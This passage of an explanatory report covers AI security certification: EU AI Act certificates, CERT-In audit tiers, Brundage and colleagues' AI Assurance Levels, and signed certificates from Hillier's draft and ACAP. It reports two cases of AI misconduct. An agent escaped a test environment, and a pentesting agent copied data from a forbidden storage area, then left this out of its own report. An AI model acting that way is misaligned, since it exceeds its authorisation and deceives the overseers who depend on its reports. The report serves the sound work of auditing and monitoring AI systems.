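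Under Article 44, the certificate can last up to four years for the uses listed in the Act, or five for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't correct the problem in time. Four years is a long time for evidence about attacks to stay current, since a certificate issued four years before BSI's announcement would predate ChatGPT.

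Article 42(2) requires authorities to presume that a system meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it has a certificate under a European cybersecurity scheme whose reference the Commission has published. The presumption covers only what the certificate covers, so it would not extend to data poisoning if the scheme ignored it. A "statement of conformity" under such a scheme also counts, and EU law allows schemes to let manufacturers issue these statements themselves at the lowest assurance level.

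By the end of 2025, this shortcut had little practical use. The EU had adopted one cybersecurity scheme, EUCC, which applies Common Criteria to hardware and software and wasn't written for AI. The Commission hadn't published a reference to any harmonised standard for the AI Act, and it cited the delay as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules.

IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reports that the standards body ETSI published a European standard for AI security, EN 304 223, in January 2026. The standard sets out 13 principles for AI systems, from design to retirement, and covers threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. But the European Commission had asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI Act's harmonised standards, so a company that follows EN 304 223 may improve its security without being presumed to comply with the Act.

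The rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as Biometric Update reports. The rules for AI in products under other safety laws now apply from 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If the standards and specifications aren't ready by December 2027, every new biometric system in the high-risk group will need a notified body. As of October 2026, neither BSI nor its German competitor DEKRA had announced becoming one.

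### India's audits and California's bills

Cert-In published 107 pages of AI security audit guidelines on 4 November 2026. They cover companies that develop or use AI in India and foreign companies that serve Indian users, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework*. A system falls into one of four risk tiers depending on how independently it acts, how sensitive its data is, how many people it affects and how easily someone can undo the harm.

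A company can assess a low-risk system itself. A moderate-risk system needs a yearly audit by a firm on CERT-In's approved list, and high-risk and critical systems also need approved auditors. A red team must test critical systems every year. If the auditors find two or more critical problems, or give an unsatisfactory opinion, the company needs a new audit within three months.

The guidelines also require companies to keep an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models, data, prompts, tools and software behind each system. This record is similar to the manifest proposed earlier for Parcel Helper. According to *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (Aryan, 2026), changes to prompts and configurations must also be traceable and independently verifiable. But the audit produces an opinion, not a certificate that customers can check. The guidelines don't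 state their legal basis, when they take effect or what happens to companies that ignore them.

Some American proposals would produce certificates. In one group, described by the Institute for Law and AI, a state sets safety goals and licenses private organisations, which compete to certify developers. The version of SB 813 introduced in California in 2025 followed this approach, and its certificate would have helped a developer defend itself in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The Institute objects to letting developers choose their own assessors, and a certificate with legal benefits would give them more reason to choose a lenient assessor. The 2025 version of another Californian bill, AB 1405, dealt only with auditors. It would have required them to register with the state and give the audited company a report, but it didn't create a certificate.

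### AI Assurance Levels

A certificate or audit report rarely shows how hard the assessor tried to find out whether the company was telling the truth. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear in audits of companies that develop the most capable AI systems. Two of the authors work for AIUC.

| Level | Typical length | What it can detect | What it can miss | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
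| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; secret systems; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
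| AAL-3, high | Years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Perhaps late 2027 |

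The last two dates depend on large investments starting soon. Brundage and colleagues do not consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

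The level describes how confident the auditor is, not how secure the system is. An auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-1 finding is a plain test claim: a three-week evaluation through an API found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

The higher levels mainly make it harder for the company to deceive its auditors. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. At AAL-4, they rely on hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections, and several teams work independently. These methods help establish whether the test ran as stated and whether the system in use is the one tested, but they help less with attacks that nobody has thought of.

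Brundage and colleagues also explain how an accurate finding can mislead. An auditor may examine a company's best-protected product and miss an internal tool with wider permissions. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as in the three-agent experiment described earlier. A company may protect its public API well but leave the model's weights easy to steal, or someone may relax a filter or add a tool after the audit.

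For this last problem, they recommend that findings lapse when their assumptions stop being true. Each finding should state the model version, safety settings and means of access it depends on, and which changes would require a new review. For Parcel Helper, the issuer could write, "This result assumes that the agent has no tool that reads delivery notes. It lapses on the day the company adds one." If the result instead expired on a fixed date in March, customers would rely on it until then, even if the company had already added such a tool.

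But such a condition works only if someone notices the change. Brundage and colleagues therefore want automated monitoring for the parts that change fastest, reviews after major releases and incidents, and deep assessments once or twice a year for things that change slowly, such as company culture. They admit there is no agreement on how large a change must be to require a new assessment.

### Signed certificates that anyone can check

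Some issuers now offer, and some draft standards propose, certificates with signatures that outsiders can check. *AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026), an internet draft, proposes a signed record of how well a company governs its AI. Anyone can submit an internet draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Such drafts have no official standing and expire after at most six months. Hillier works for Certisyn, which has a commercial interest in the design.

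The record covers eight areas, including the company's list of AI systems, its access controls and its response to incidents. Each area gets one of three grades: "Documented", "Operational" or "Adversarial-ready". The overall grade is normally the lowest of the eight, so strong logging can't make up for weak access control, as it can under HITRUST, which averages scores. For the top grade, the company must also check in real time that any AI system under test stays inside its test environment. Hillier added this rule in response to an agent's escape from a test environment.

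The issuer hashes the record with its own identity and the time, and stores the hash in a public ledger. Anyone with the record can then confirm that it hasn't changed. The draft requires that the same claims and evidence always produce the same record. But it leaves out the scoring method, and much of the evidence would be private company logs, so outsiders couldn't recalculate the grades. Hillier says that the design doesn't address whether the AI systems are correct or safe.

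ACAP's certificates are based on tests of the system itself. They cover AI agents that look for security weaknesses in other systems, as human penetration testers do. Buyers worry that such an agent might attack something it wasn't authorised to touch. ACAP's *How do I know it won't do something I didn't authorise?* explains that separate software records every tool call and network connection during the test. An agent that makes even one query to a forbidden system fails, however well it did otherwise. ACAP gives the example of an agent it refused to certify, which scored 91% on attacking skills but copied data from a forbidden storage area and left this out of its own report.

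An agent that passes receives a JSON Web Token, a common format for signed data. The token has three parts: the first identifies the signing method, the second contains the data, and the third is a signature on the other two. Anyone can decode the data, and anyone with the issuer's public key can check the signature. ACAP provides a program for this that works without an account or any contact with ACAP. In ACAP's example, the program displays the certificate's level, the company's name, the issue and expiry dates, a pass for safety, and confirmation that the token is valid.

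Like the specimen's signature, this one shows only that the holder of ACAP's private key approved these data. The example output doesn't identify the tests or the agent, let alone the agent's version or hash. If the company sold two agents, or replaced the tested one the next day, a customer would see the same result. The token also can't show whether ACAP withdrew it after signing, so readers need a separate way to check.

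ACAP could fix much of this by adding a hash of the agent's manifest, a hash of the test suite and the address of an entry in a transparency log. A customer with the manifest could then identify the certified version, and anyone could look up earlier failures and later withdrawals. They would still have to trust that the monitoring software worked and that ACAP recorded the real result, unless ACAP ran the test in trusted hardware, as in Attestable Audits, or published a proof.
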